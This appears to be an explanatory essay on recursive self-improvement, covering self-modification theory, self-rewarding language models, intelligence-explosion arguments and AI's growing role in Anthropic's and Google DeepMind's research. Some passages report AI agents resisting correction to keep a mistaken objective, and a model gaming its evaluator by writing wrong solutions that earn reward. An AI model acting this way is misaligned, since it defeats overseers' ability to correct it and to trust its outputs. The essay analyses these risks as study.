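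| Agent | Value of "keep" | Value of "edit" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Edit |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 10 × 0 = 0 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent corrupts its utility function because it uses the new function to score the blank pages. The ignorant agent scores with the right function but wrongly assumes that it will keep writing good summaries after the edit, so it has no reason to avoid the edit and may make it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its objective.

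Everitt and colleagues prove each result in general. For a hedonistic agent, always switching to the constant function is an optimal policy. For an ignorant agent, self-modification makes no difference to the value it calculates. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy can still modify itself, but every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function in the situations that actually arise.

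*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved earlier that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Under that rule, the ignorant agent in the table would keep its utility function, but only because its two options are tied and the rule breaks ties in favor of no change. The newer theorem covers realistic agents however they break ties.

A realistic agent protects a mistaken objective just as firmly. Suppose the designers gave the program the count of names as its utility function and now want to replace it with readers' understanding. By the count, its present summaries score 0.9 each, and those it would write after the correction score 0.4. Over ten summaries, the totals are 9 and 4, so the agent prefers to keep the mistaken objective. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such agents will resist correction. They add that an agent whose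 utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want may turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and how. It doesn't rule out the agent tampering with what it observes, for example by altering a chess program so that it reports wins. It also doesn't cover ordinary training. Everitt and colleagues don't count the updates of a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm as self-modifications, because a single fixed program determines how the agent's behaviour changes with experience. A language model could therefore drift during training even if the theorem is true. It also isn't clear that any current language model values its future in one of these three ways.

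### A language model that grades its own answers

In 2024, researchers at Meta and New York University let a language model supply its own reward. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights. They finetuned it on 3,200 instructions with answers by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers, which they had selected to agree with human rankings. They then repeated this loop:

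1. A separate, fixed model writes new instructions.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each.
3. The same model grades each answer three times out of five points, using a fixed prompt that asks about qualities such as relevance and clarity, and the program averages the grades.
4. The program pairs the best answer with the worst and trains the model to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely.

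The next version of the model then writes and grades the next set of answers. Yuan and colleagues compared three versions, the first of which had only the initial finetuning:

| Version | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | Agreement with human rankings of two answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| Second | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| Third | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The model therefore improved at grading as well as answering, although the loop added no new examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues suggest that grading improved because it is a form of instruction following, and the model got better at following instructions in general. The initial grading examples had raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, from 65.1%, and the loop added 3.0 points, so most of the model's skill as a judge came from data that people had ranked.

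The wording of the standard mattered even more. Before the model had seen any grading examples, it agreed with people 65.1% of the time using the chosen prompt but only 26.6% using another five-point prompt. People picked the better prompt, and the loop couldn't change it.

The measures of progress also came from outside the system. They included GPT-4's judgments, existing human rankings and a blind comparison in which the researchers judged answers to 50 instructions. Another model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop each round of training. By these measures, the model was still improving at the third version, where Yuan and colleagues stopped, though they expected the gains to level off eventually. The model improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning. Its answers also became more than twice as long. Judges tend to rate longer answers more highly, so some of the apparent improvement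 may reflect a bias toward length that the model and GPT-4 share.

### Training the judge as well

The self-rewarding loop never trains the model specifically to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds this training through a meta-judge, which grades the model's judgments so that the model can learn from the better ones. The method needed an extra control on length because answers otherwise kept getting longer. It also leaves open what corrects the meta-judge.

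Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tried to train a judge without relying on any model's scores. Their system has three parts. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. The Challenger earns more when the Solver scores badly, with a penalty for repeating tasks, and the Solver earns more when it scores well. The Judge then trains on pairs of answers in which the method of production determines which answer counts as better:

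- The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from the Solver's answers to smaller subtasks ranks above one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

The Challenger and Solver started as copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, and the Judge was an existing reward model with 8 billion weights. The scores are averages on benchmarks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing. R-Zero is an earlier system that rewards the answer most of its attempts agree on.

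| System | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a frozen Judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

With a trained Judge, scores rose through all ten rounds that Chu and colleagues report, gaining 9.47 points in total on checkable tasks and 11.23 on open-ended ones. With a frozen Judge, they kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, while R-Zero's scores peaked after two rounds and then declined. The frozen Judge still achieved about 80% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% of the gain on open-ended ones, so training the Judge mattered mainly for open-ended tasks, which have no answer key.

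Chu and colleagues used the benchmarks as the outside standard but also to choose when to stop each run, which probably makes all the trained systems look slightly better than they are. They also asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. It agreed with the first ranking rule 87.9% of the time at the start and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. It agreed with the second rule only 21.1% of the time in the first round, because the Solver wasn't yet good enough at the subtasks, but 70% to 80% of the time towards the end. The second rule's ranking was supposed to hold by construction, but this outside check showed that it was usually wrong at first.

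Both systems make the same one of the four kinds of change: they change the judge, but neither can drop the goal of producing good answers. In the self-rewarding model, the grading prompt is the standard, and it stays fixed while the weights that apply it change. J-Zero is harder to classify because its Judge has no written standard and the Judge's scores are the Solver's main reward, so one could also describe the training as a series of new proxies. But people wrote the two ranking rules that determine what the Judge learns to prefer, and the loop cannot revise them.

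*RubricEM* (2026) describes a system that comes closer to changing its own objective. The judge's stored scoring criteria change as the agent's attempts reveal new kinds of failure, so the written standard changes as well as how it is applied. As long as the criteria serve a fixed task, such a system is changing its proxy reward and not its final objective.

### Drift in models that reward themselves

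A model can also move away from its objective while its reward keeps rising. Suppose a model attempts the same question ten times, answering 12, which is wrong, six times and 14, which is right, four times. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. The average reward is therefore 0.6, while accuracy is 40%. Training on this reward makes 12 more likely. When the model answers 12 all ten times, the average reward is 1.0 and accuracy is zero. If 14 had been the most common answer, the same procedure would have raised accuracy to 100%.

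The reward depends on the model's own behaviour, so it strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), which studies this kind of training, cites evidence that such rewards mostly sharpen the model's initial preferences. It also cites several reports that training eventually collapses.

The risk may be greater when one network has several roles. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), a single model writes questions, answers them and judges the answers, and each update changes its weights for all three roles. Training for the other two roles can therefore shift how it judges. As a judge, it is rewarded for formatting its output correctly, but not for judging more accurately.

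*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a severe case of this kind of drift. A model wrote solutions to reasoning problems and was rewarded based on an evaluator's answers to questions about those solutions. Accuracy improved at first, then levelled off. When training continued long after that, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write incorrect solutions that made the evaluator answer "Yes". Its reasoning also became formulaic and disconnected from the problems. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse.

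## Which levels do the arguments for recursive self-improvement require?

The best-known arguments for recursive self-improvement, most of which predate today's language models, concern machines that design better machines. They seldom specify whether a machine's weights, learning rule or architecture has to change. Their premises require far less self-modification than a Gödel machine can perform.

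### Machines that design machines

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the argument that Good built on this definition. It has four steps:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
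2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better than people at designing machines.
3. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine could do the same, and so on, which produces an "intelligence explosion".

The third step needs a further premise, that the machine designs better than the people who designed it. If so, it should be able to improve on their best design, which is the machine itself. But Good compares the machine with a single person, whereas a large team may have worked on it for years. Salamon (2011) supplies the premise by saying that the feedback may begin once an AI is better at AI design than the team of programmers that brought it to that point. The fourth step assumes that the improvements don't shrink too quickly, which Good took for granted.

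Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require the first machine to change. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He saw that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with something much better, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

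The machine's objective can stay the same throughout. The realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues describe would have a reason to build a successor only if it served their current utility function.

### Extending the method

In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument more explicit premises. He starts with an AI at human level and supposes that people built it by an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Extending the method then yields an AI more intelligent than any person. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible in this sense, because parents can't simply adjust it to have more intelligent children. For a neural network, the method is the whole training pipeline, so people could extend it by using more data, a better learning rule or a different architecture.

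The rest of the argument is an induction. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, summarizes it as a chain in which each AI produces a slightly more capable one, until some later generation is superintelligent. The chain depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. In the wording Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Without this premise, capability could level off even if every AI in the chain were more capable than the last.

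The method has to be modifiable, and it lies outside the AI systems it produces. If we treat a single AI in the chain as the system, it modifies nothing about itself, and only the chain changes as each new AI replaces the last.

Chalmers also identifies a possible obstacle. As Yampolskiy explains, the abilities we care about might not correspond to the ability to design better software. If people select each AI for how well it converses, successive AIs might get better at conversation for many generations without getting better at AI research.

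### Reinvesting the gains

In his 2008 essay *Recursion Magic*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky approaches the question through economics, asking how much of an improvement goes into better tools that people can use to make still better tools. Better programming languages count because people use them to write further programming languages, but faster office work doesn't. He also questions whether computer science would be far behind today if nobody had invented the mouse.

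His 2013 paper calls the key quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment. A system spends mental work on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and these let it do more mental work. His comparison is with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction. The number k is how many further neutrons each neutron produces on average. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out; if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Yudkowsky describes three outcomes for AI:

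- In an intelligence *fizzle*, returns fall so quickly that reinvestment soon stops paying.
- In an intelligence *combustion*, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, but no single system contributes more than a small part of the total.
- In an intelligence *explosion*, a system reinvests its gains quickly and gets back much more than it put in.

The case for the third outcome rests on a contrast between AI and people. Humans have invented farming, science and computers, but they couldn't use these inventions to enlarge their brains or rewrite the low-level algorithms of their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so it should grow much faster. This argument gives deep changes a larger role than Good's does. But it also includes buying or stealing more hardware, which changes none of the five levels, and Yudkowsky uses "agency" to include groups of cooperating systems.

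Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* expresses a similar idea as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom emphasizes the crossover, the point after which the system supplies most of the effort itself. If its effort grows in proportion to its capability and recalcitrance stays constant, capability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to capability, the two increases cancel and capability grows linearly.

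It is hard to determine whether recalcitrance rises or falls. The cost of computing fell exponentially for decades, but this is ambiguous evidence of falling recalcitrance. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that people also put more and more effort into computing, and that progress in other industries contributed.

| Argument | What must change | Must the system change itself? | Must the final objective change? |
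|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that design machines | The design of the next machine | No, it can build a successor | No |
| Extendible method | The method that produces AI systems | No, the argument is about successors | No |
| Cognitive reinvestment | Hardware, speed or algorithms | No, though it may | No |
| Optimization power and recalcitrance | Any part that responds to design effort | No, though it may | No |

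Some definitions of recursive self-improvement require more than these arguments do. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, separate "bounded self-refinement", which works toward a fixed external standard, from "open-ended" recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. They describe the bounded kind as convergent. That is true when the standard is a benchmark with 200 tasks, since no system can solve more than 200. But some fixed standards have no maximum, such as the size of the largest number a system can factor. An improvement process needs a standard that leaves room for improvement, and replacing the old standard is only one way to get one.

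Yampolskiy reports a formal definition by Matt Mahoney that, by contrast, requires a constant goal. In this definition, each program in a sequence writes the next one, which must be better on the same measure.

### Does the improver have to improve?

Yampolskiy distinguishes three kinds of self-changing software. Self-modification, as in a computer virus that disguises its code, needn't improve anything. Weak self-improvement makes a program perform better, often by tuning its parameters, but doesn't change its basic algorithm and soon has diminishing returns. Strong, or recursive, self-improvement requires a system that also "gets better at getting better".

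He illustrates the difference with a program that speeds up other programs. If it works on its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would stop improving. Buying more memory doesn't count as recursive either, because the system is no better at improving itself afterwards, but inventing a faster kind of memory would count.

Yampolskiy's description of the strong kind combines three conditions: the improver improves, the system can replace its original algorithm with a completely different one several times, and the gains continue without diminishing returns. A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. The faster program improves its improver a little, since it does the same optimizing work in less time, but its gains vanish. A system could also keep improving its improver without ever replacing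 the basic algorithm.

Language models make this last possibility important. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, class nearly all current language models and agents as weak self-improvers because these systems rely on machine learning algorithms to improve at tasks. That classification seems too hasty if the model does the research. Suppose a model proposes experiments, writes training code and selects data for the next version. Its skill at this work is stored in its weights, so the weights are part of the improver. If training improves those weights, the next version is a better researcher, even though AdamW still applies every update and the architecture is unchanged.

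SEAL is a small example, since its outer loop changed only weights but made the model better at producing its own updates.

Not every improvement in the weights helps in this way. A model might become better at writing poetry without becoming better at research. To test whether a change helps, one could have the old and new models each produce a successor from the same starting point with the same computing budget. If the new model's successor is reliably better, the improver has improved, whichever level changed. Comparing how much each version gained in its own round doesn't show this, because the later version may have faced a harder problem.

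Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose a stricter condition, that complete autonomous recursive self-improvement may require introspection, a system's ability to simulate its own operation. To modify itself completely, a bare language model would need an adequate description of its own parameters and of the mechanisms that run them. Such a description may well be necessary for editing parameters directly. But to write a training script, a model has to understand the procedure that produces weights. It can succeed without knowing what any particular weight does, just as human researchers train networks whose weights they can't interpret.

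Classification is also harder when people take part in the improvement. Yampolskiy distinguishes direct self-improvement by one system from indirect improvement by a team of people and AI systems. He doubts that present teams count as self-improving, because the scientists themselves are not enhanced. But a team gets better at making improvements if its tools make it better at building the next tools. Whether that is *self*-improvement depends on whether the people count as part of the system.

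### A minimal growth model

Suppose the improver does improve. How fast progress then becomes depends on how strongly capability affects the rate of further improvement. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the equation that recent models commonly use:

rate of improvement = k × Aʳ

A is the system's capability, k scales the pace of improvement, and the exponent r determines how strongly that pace depends on A. In the examples below, A starts at 1.0 and k is 0.1.

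If r is 0, Aʳ is 1 however capable the system becomes, so the rate stays at 0.1 and capability rises in a straight line.

If r is 1, the rate of improvement is proportional to capability, so capability grows exponentially.

If r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate of growth. When r is 2, capability reaches 2 after 5 units of time, 10 after 9 units and 100 after 9.9. It would exceed every finite number before 10 units had passed, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord expects a real process to depart from the equation before that point, but the equation could still describe much of the earlier growth.

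AI systems usually improve in separate rounds, such as new versions of a model, rather than continuously. Ten rounds from 1.0 give these results:

| Gain in each round | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 (r = 0) | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 10% of current capability (r = 1) | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| 0.1 × capability squared (r = 2) | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.80 | 6.13 |
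| Starts at 0.1 and halves each time | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.20 |

After one round, all four systems are at 1.10. We therefore can't tell from a single successful round of self-improvement which of these futures will follow, and even after two rounds the differences would be hard to detect on most benchmarks.

In the last row, each round covers half of the remaining distance to 1.2. The system improves ten times in a row and would go on improving forever, but it never reaches 1.2. The induction in Chalmers' argument fails for such a system.

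No row of the table specifies a level. A system that rewrites its learning rule and architecture every round could follow the last row if useful rewrites are running out, and a system that changes only its weights could follow the second row if better weights make it a proportionately better researcher. The level a system changes therefore doesn't by itself determine whether each change speeds up the next without returns falling too fast.

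Even from the constant gain in the first row, we can't tell whether the improver has improved. Its rounds may not affect its research ability at all, or each version may be a better researcher than the last while the remaining problems become harder at the same rate. An agent that can improve its ability to improve itself won't necessarily gain exponentially more with each step, although LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on a discussion forum, claims it will. With r at 0.5, a more capable system always improves faster, but it never grows exponentially and reaches only 2.25 after 10 units of time.

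The value of r also depends on how one measures capability. Ord gives the example of a chess player's Elo score, which is a logarithm of the underlying strength that determines the player's odds of winning. If a program gains 100 Elo points a year, its Elo score grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 each year. The same history fits r = 0 when measured by Elo score and r = 1 when measured by odds. An estimate of r is meaningful only for a stated measure, and there is no agreed measure of intelligence.

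### Rounds of different lengths

When r is 2, the continuous equation reaches infinity after 10 units of time, but the round-by-round version reaches only 6.13 after 10 rounds. Ord shows that this difference is general. If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so a singularity is impossible however large r is. Growth can still be faster than exponential.

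For a singularity, the time per round, which Ord calls the generation time, must shrink toward zero fast enough. He describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the computers they are working to make faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Real generation times can't become arbitrarily short, since even a very efficient training run takes some time. Ord therefore concludes that when growth happens in rounds, super-exponential growth by default has no singularity, although this case is rare in the continuous equations.

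The level that changes does affect the generation time. An edited scaffold can run within seconds, training a new model may take months, and building a chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky's nuclear example shows how strongly generation time affects the speed of growth. In the first reactor, k was 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that appeared late. Without that dependence, they would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. His explosion scenario likewise depends on improvements that an AI can make without waiting for new chip factories.

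There may be a trade-off between depth and speed. Changes to the scaffold are shallow because they leave the model's weights the same, but they allow many quick rounds of modification. A new architecture may offer a larger gain, but the system has to wait for a training run before it can use that gain to produce the next.

### Does a fixed part set a ceiling?

There is a serious argument that changing weights alone isn't enough. A fixed architecture can express only certain functions, and a fixed learning rule may be unable to find the best of them, so the system can improve only up to some finite level. In the toy model without a bias term, no amount of training can fit both (0, 1) and (1, 2). Wang and colleagues derive another limit of this kind, on the number of accepted edits. To keep improving, the argument goes, a system must eventually change the parts that impose these limits.

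The conclusion that some ceiling exists seems right, but it also applies to systems that can change everything about themselves. Yampolskiy lists physical limits on the speed, energy use and communication of any computer, and adds that some problems, such as checkers, have a solution that nobody can improve on. A ceiling matters only if it is low. Suppose a system improves by 10% each round and its architecture imposes a ceiling of 1,000 times its starting capability. The system will take 73 rounds to reach it, and until then its progress may look exactly like that of a system without a ceiling.

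The limits of what present architectures can achieve are hard to estimate. The limits of a single pass through a network don't apply to an agent that can write notes, run programs and return to a problem many times. People invented mathematics and computers using brains whose learning mechanisms have stayed broadly the same for thousands of years. Yudkowsky uses this comparison to argue that changing the brain itself would bring far larger gains, but it also shows that a learner with largely fixed mechanisms can achieve a great deal. Good thought machine intelligence probably has no ceiling, though he allowed that there might be one until more gifted people worked on the problem.

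A system can also build a successor that doesn't share its limitation. A network that lacks a bias term can't add one by training its weights, but a program that designs networks can include one in the next network. ASI-Arch already uses language models to propose new network architectures. When systems are improved this way, the architecture has to stay fixed only within each generation, so successors can exceed the first system's ceiling even though the first system never does.

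Building a successor may require a full training run, which lengthens the time between generations. The first system also has to judge whether the successor is better and whether it will pursue the same objective. The difficulties that Fallenstein and Soares found for agents that try to prove such things also apply here.

Two more abstract arguments would put a ceiling on successors as well. Yampolskiy presents one as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so the original program could solve it after all. This works only if a program's abilities include those of every program it might later become. By that standard, the toy model at w = 0 can already predict 2 for the input 1, and training never improves any learner. Counting improvement as an ability the system had from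 the start ignores the practical difference between having the solution now and having it after 73 rounds.

The other is Mahoney's result that the complexity of the nth program in a self-improving sequence grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. This is because, if each program writes the next without outside input, the first program and the number n are enough to reconstruct the nth. Writing down a number up to a million takes about 20 bits, so a million rounds add only about 20 bits of information. But this limits only information, and a short program can be very capable given enough computing time. The result also doesn't cover systems that learn from the world, since every experiment can bring in information that the first program didn't contain.

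### The case for diminishing returns

Sceptics can accept that a system may change any of its parts and still expect it to improve little. In the fizzle scenario, linear gains in performance on most interesting tasks require exponentially more computing. In Yudkowsky's formula for this, w units of mental work bring a return of log(w), reinvesting that return yields log(w + log(w)), and so on. Starting with 100 units and using natural logarithms, the values are 4.605, 4.650 and 4.651, so reinvestment adds almost nothing after the first round.

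Phil Goetz, replying to Yudkowsky's 2008 essays, argued that research on a single subject has logarithmic returns. As he recalled, steady improvement in computer chips had required exponentially growing investment. An AI that keeps studying how to improve itself is also working on a single subject, so he expected the same returns from it.

Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving process should either flatline or blow up, since only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would produce steady progress. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff*, another of the 2008 essays, objected that Yudkowsky also denied that any mathematics could predict the course of such a process. If so, it is unclear how he could know that steady progress is unlikely. The growth model gives another reason for doubt, because progress neither stops nor becomes exponential across a wide range of values of r, from 0 to 1 exclusive.

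Economists have a more detailed way to express diminishing returns. Ord discusses a model from Charles Jones's 1995 theory of growth, which researchers have adapted to AI. Here A measures efficiency, so doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. Two effects work against them. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, which the model expresses with a number λ no greater than 1. And good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which it expresses with a number β greater than 0. With a constant amount of computing power, the result is

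r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is therefore faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6, a β of 0.4 gives r = 1.2, and a β of 0.8 gives r = 0.8. Modest disagreements about how quickly ideas run out can change whether the forecast is for faster-than-exponential growth.

This model may still be too favourable, because it counts only labour, while AI research also requires experiments that even a clever researcher has to wait for. Suppose a round of research takes ten weeks, five for thinking and writing code and five for training runs. If the AI thinks ten times as fast, the round takes five and a half weeks. If it thinks infinitely fast, the round still takes five, so research is only twice as fast. The wait is no shorter for a system that rewrites its architecture than for one that changes only its weights. Finding out how real research divides between thinking and waiting would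 require measurements of research automation.

A fixed wait doesn't by itself prevent exponential growth. Five-week rounds allow ten rounds a year, and a 10% gain per round would multiply capability by about 2.6 annually. Growth slows sharply if each round also needs a larger experiment than the last. Suppose the required computing doubles every time while the supply of computers stays the same. The experiments then take 5, 10, 20 weeks and so on, and ten of them take 98 years. This is probably the hardest objection to answer, since it holds even if the AI comes up with brilliant ideas instantly.

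Better algorithms would reduce the computing that each experiment needs, but a 10% gain in efficiency hardly offsets a doubling of that need. An AI might do more by choosing its experiments well, learning from smaller ones or obtaining more computers. Yudkowsky stresses that a capable agency, unlike a heap of uranium, will look for ways around whatever limits it. He also cites human evolution as evidence that the resources needed for progress don't have to rise exponentially, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection is so unlike research that it is weak evidence about the resources experiments need.

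An AI that obtains more computers depends on the rest of the economy. Yampolskiy reports J. Storrs Hall's suggestion that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware or software than to improve itself directly, because it couldn't compete with a company like Intel. Its progress would then depend on how fast its suppliers improve, as in the combustion scenario.

A system can also misjudge its own gains. A new version may be better at chess and worse at poker, and nobody knows how to test for intelligence far above the human level. Suppose each round appears to add 10% to the system's capability, but half of that is luck in the test. After ten rounds, the system would appear to be 2.59 times as capable as it was at the start, when it was really 1.63 times as capable. Yampolskiy adds that initially harmless errors are hard to detect and may accumulate over generations until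 the system can no longer evaluate its successors correctly.

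## At which levels do current systems improve themselves, and do the gains compound?

Language models now do much of the work of developing their successors, but people still direct it. To ask whether this is self-improvement, we have to treat a company's whole development pipeline as the system, including its current models, training code, computers and researchers. Under Koch's rule, our answer then applies to the pipeline and not to any network inside it.

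### Savings that return to the model that found them

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the company's Gemini language models to rewrite programs. People supply a starting program and an automatic test that scores it. The models propose changes, the test scores each new version, and the better versions serve as examples for later proposals. The method resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that AlphaEvolve doesn't rewrite its own code.

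Google DeepMind reported four results that make it cheaper to develop or run AI:

| What AlphaEvolve rewrote | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity |
| The way Gemini's training code divides large matrix multiplications into blocks | 23% faster for that operation, 1% less training time for Gemini |
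| Low-level code for attention, a component of the Transformer | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Removes unnecessary bits |

The second result shows why a large gain on one part can be a small gain overall. An operation that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If this shortens the whole training run by 1%, the operation accounted for only about 5% of the run's time.

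None of the four results changes any of the five levels. The new code computes what the old code did, only faster or with fewer resources, so Gemini's data, learning rule, architecture and objective all stay the same. The savings still benefit the system that found them, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and the faster code is used to train Gemini models. Chen, Wang and Qu cite AlphaEvolve as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. But a 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by one day. For the gains to compound, that day would have to help produce a Gemini model that finds more savings than it otherwise would, and Google DeepMind's results don't show whether this happens.

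### What AI changes in Anthropic's pipeline

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, describes a later filing with the US financial regulator that puts the figure above 90% for September. According to the filing, Claude also runs experiments, generates and processes training data, and automates evaluations.

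| Level | Claude's reported part in it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Generates and processes some of it | How much of the data, and how much it helps |
| Weights | Writes code for the training that changes them | How much better the resulting weights are |
| Learning rule | Rewrites training code and runs experiments | Whether any released model uses an optimizer that Claude designed |
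| Architecture | Can run experiments on it | Whether Claude designed any part of a released model's architecture |
| Objective | Automates evaluations | Whether Claude has changed what they reward |

The evidence that current systems improve themselves is clearest for the training data and for the code that surrounds the other levels. People still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. In an essay, Anthropic calls this a human advantage "for now" and adds that all current frontier models use the Transformer architecture and that further progress might require a new one.

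The amount of code engineers merge is poor evidence of faster research. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a piece published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more than double what an individual researcher achieves. By the third quarter, the increase in code was more than 45-fold, according to the filing.

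Outsiders can check little of this. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

### From 3 times faster to 52 times faster

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

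The company warns against reading 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the number depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Google's engineers had presumably already tuned Gemini's training code, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

The comparison between models is more informative. Since every model starts with the same code, the test shows that later Claude models are better at improving it, but not why. Researchers, larger computers and earlier Claude models all helped to produce Mythos Preview, and the test can't separate their contributions.

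People set the goal and the measure of success in this test. Anthropic also tried the more open problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model performs only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% means it performs as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

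Choosing what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, scored 51%. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model that scored 64% and 20% would win about 42% of the time overall, so it would still be worse than the researcher on average.

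### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that this figure is based on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

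In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so Claude collaborated on at least another 64% without leading it. None of the work that Anthropic measured had reached level 5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying a solution, all without a person. People therefore still decide the purpose of the 26% that Claude led and oversee it.

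To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned its level. If the model overestimated AI's contribution, the index would be too high. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A list of tasks from July may also leave out work that was common in February.

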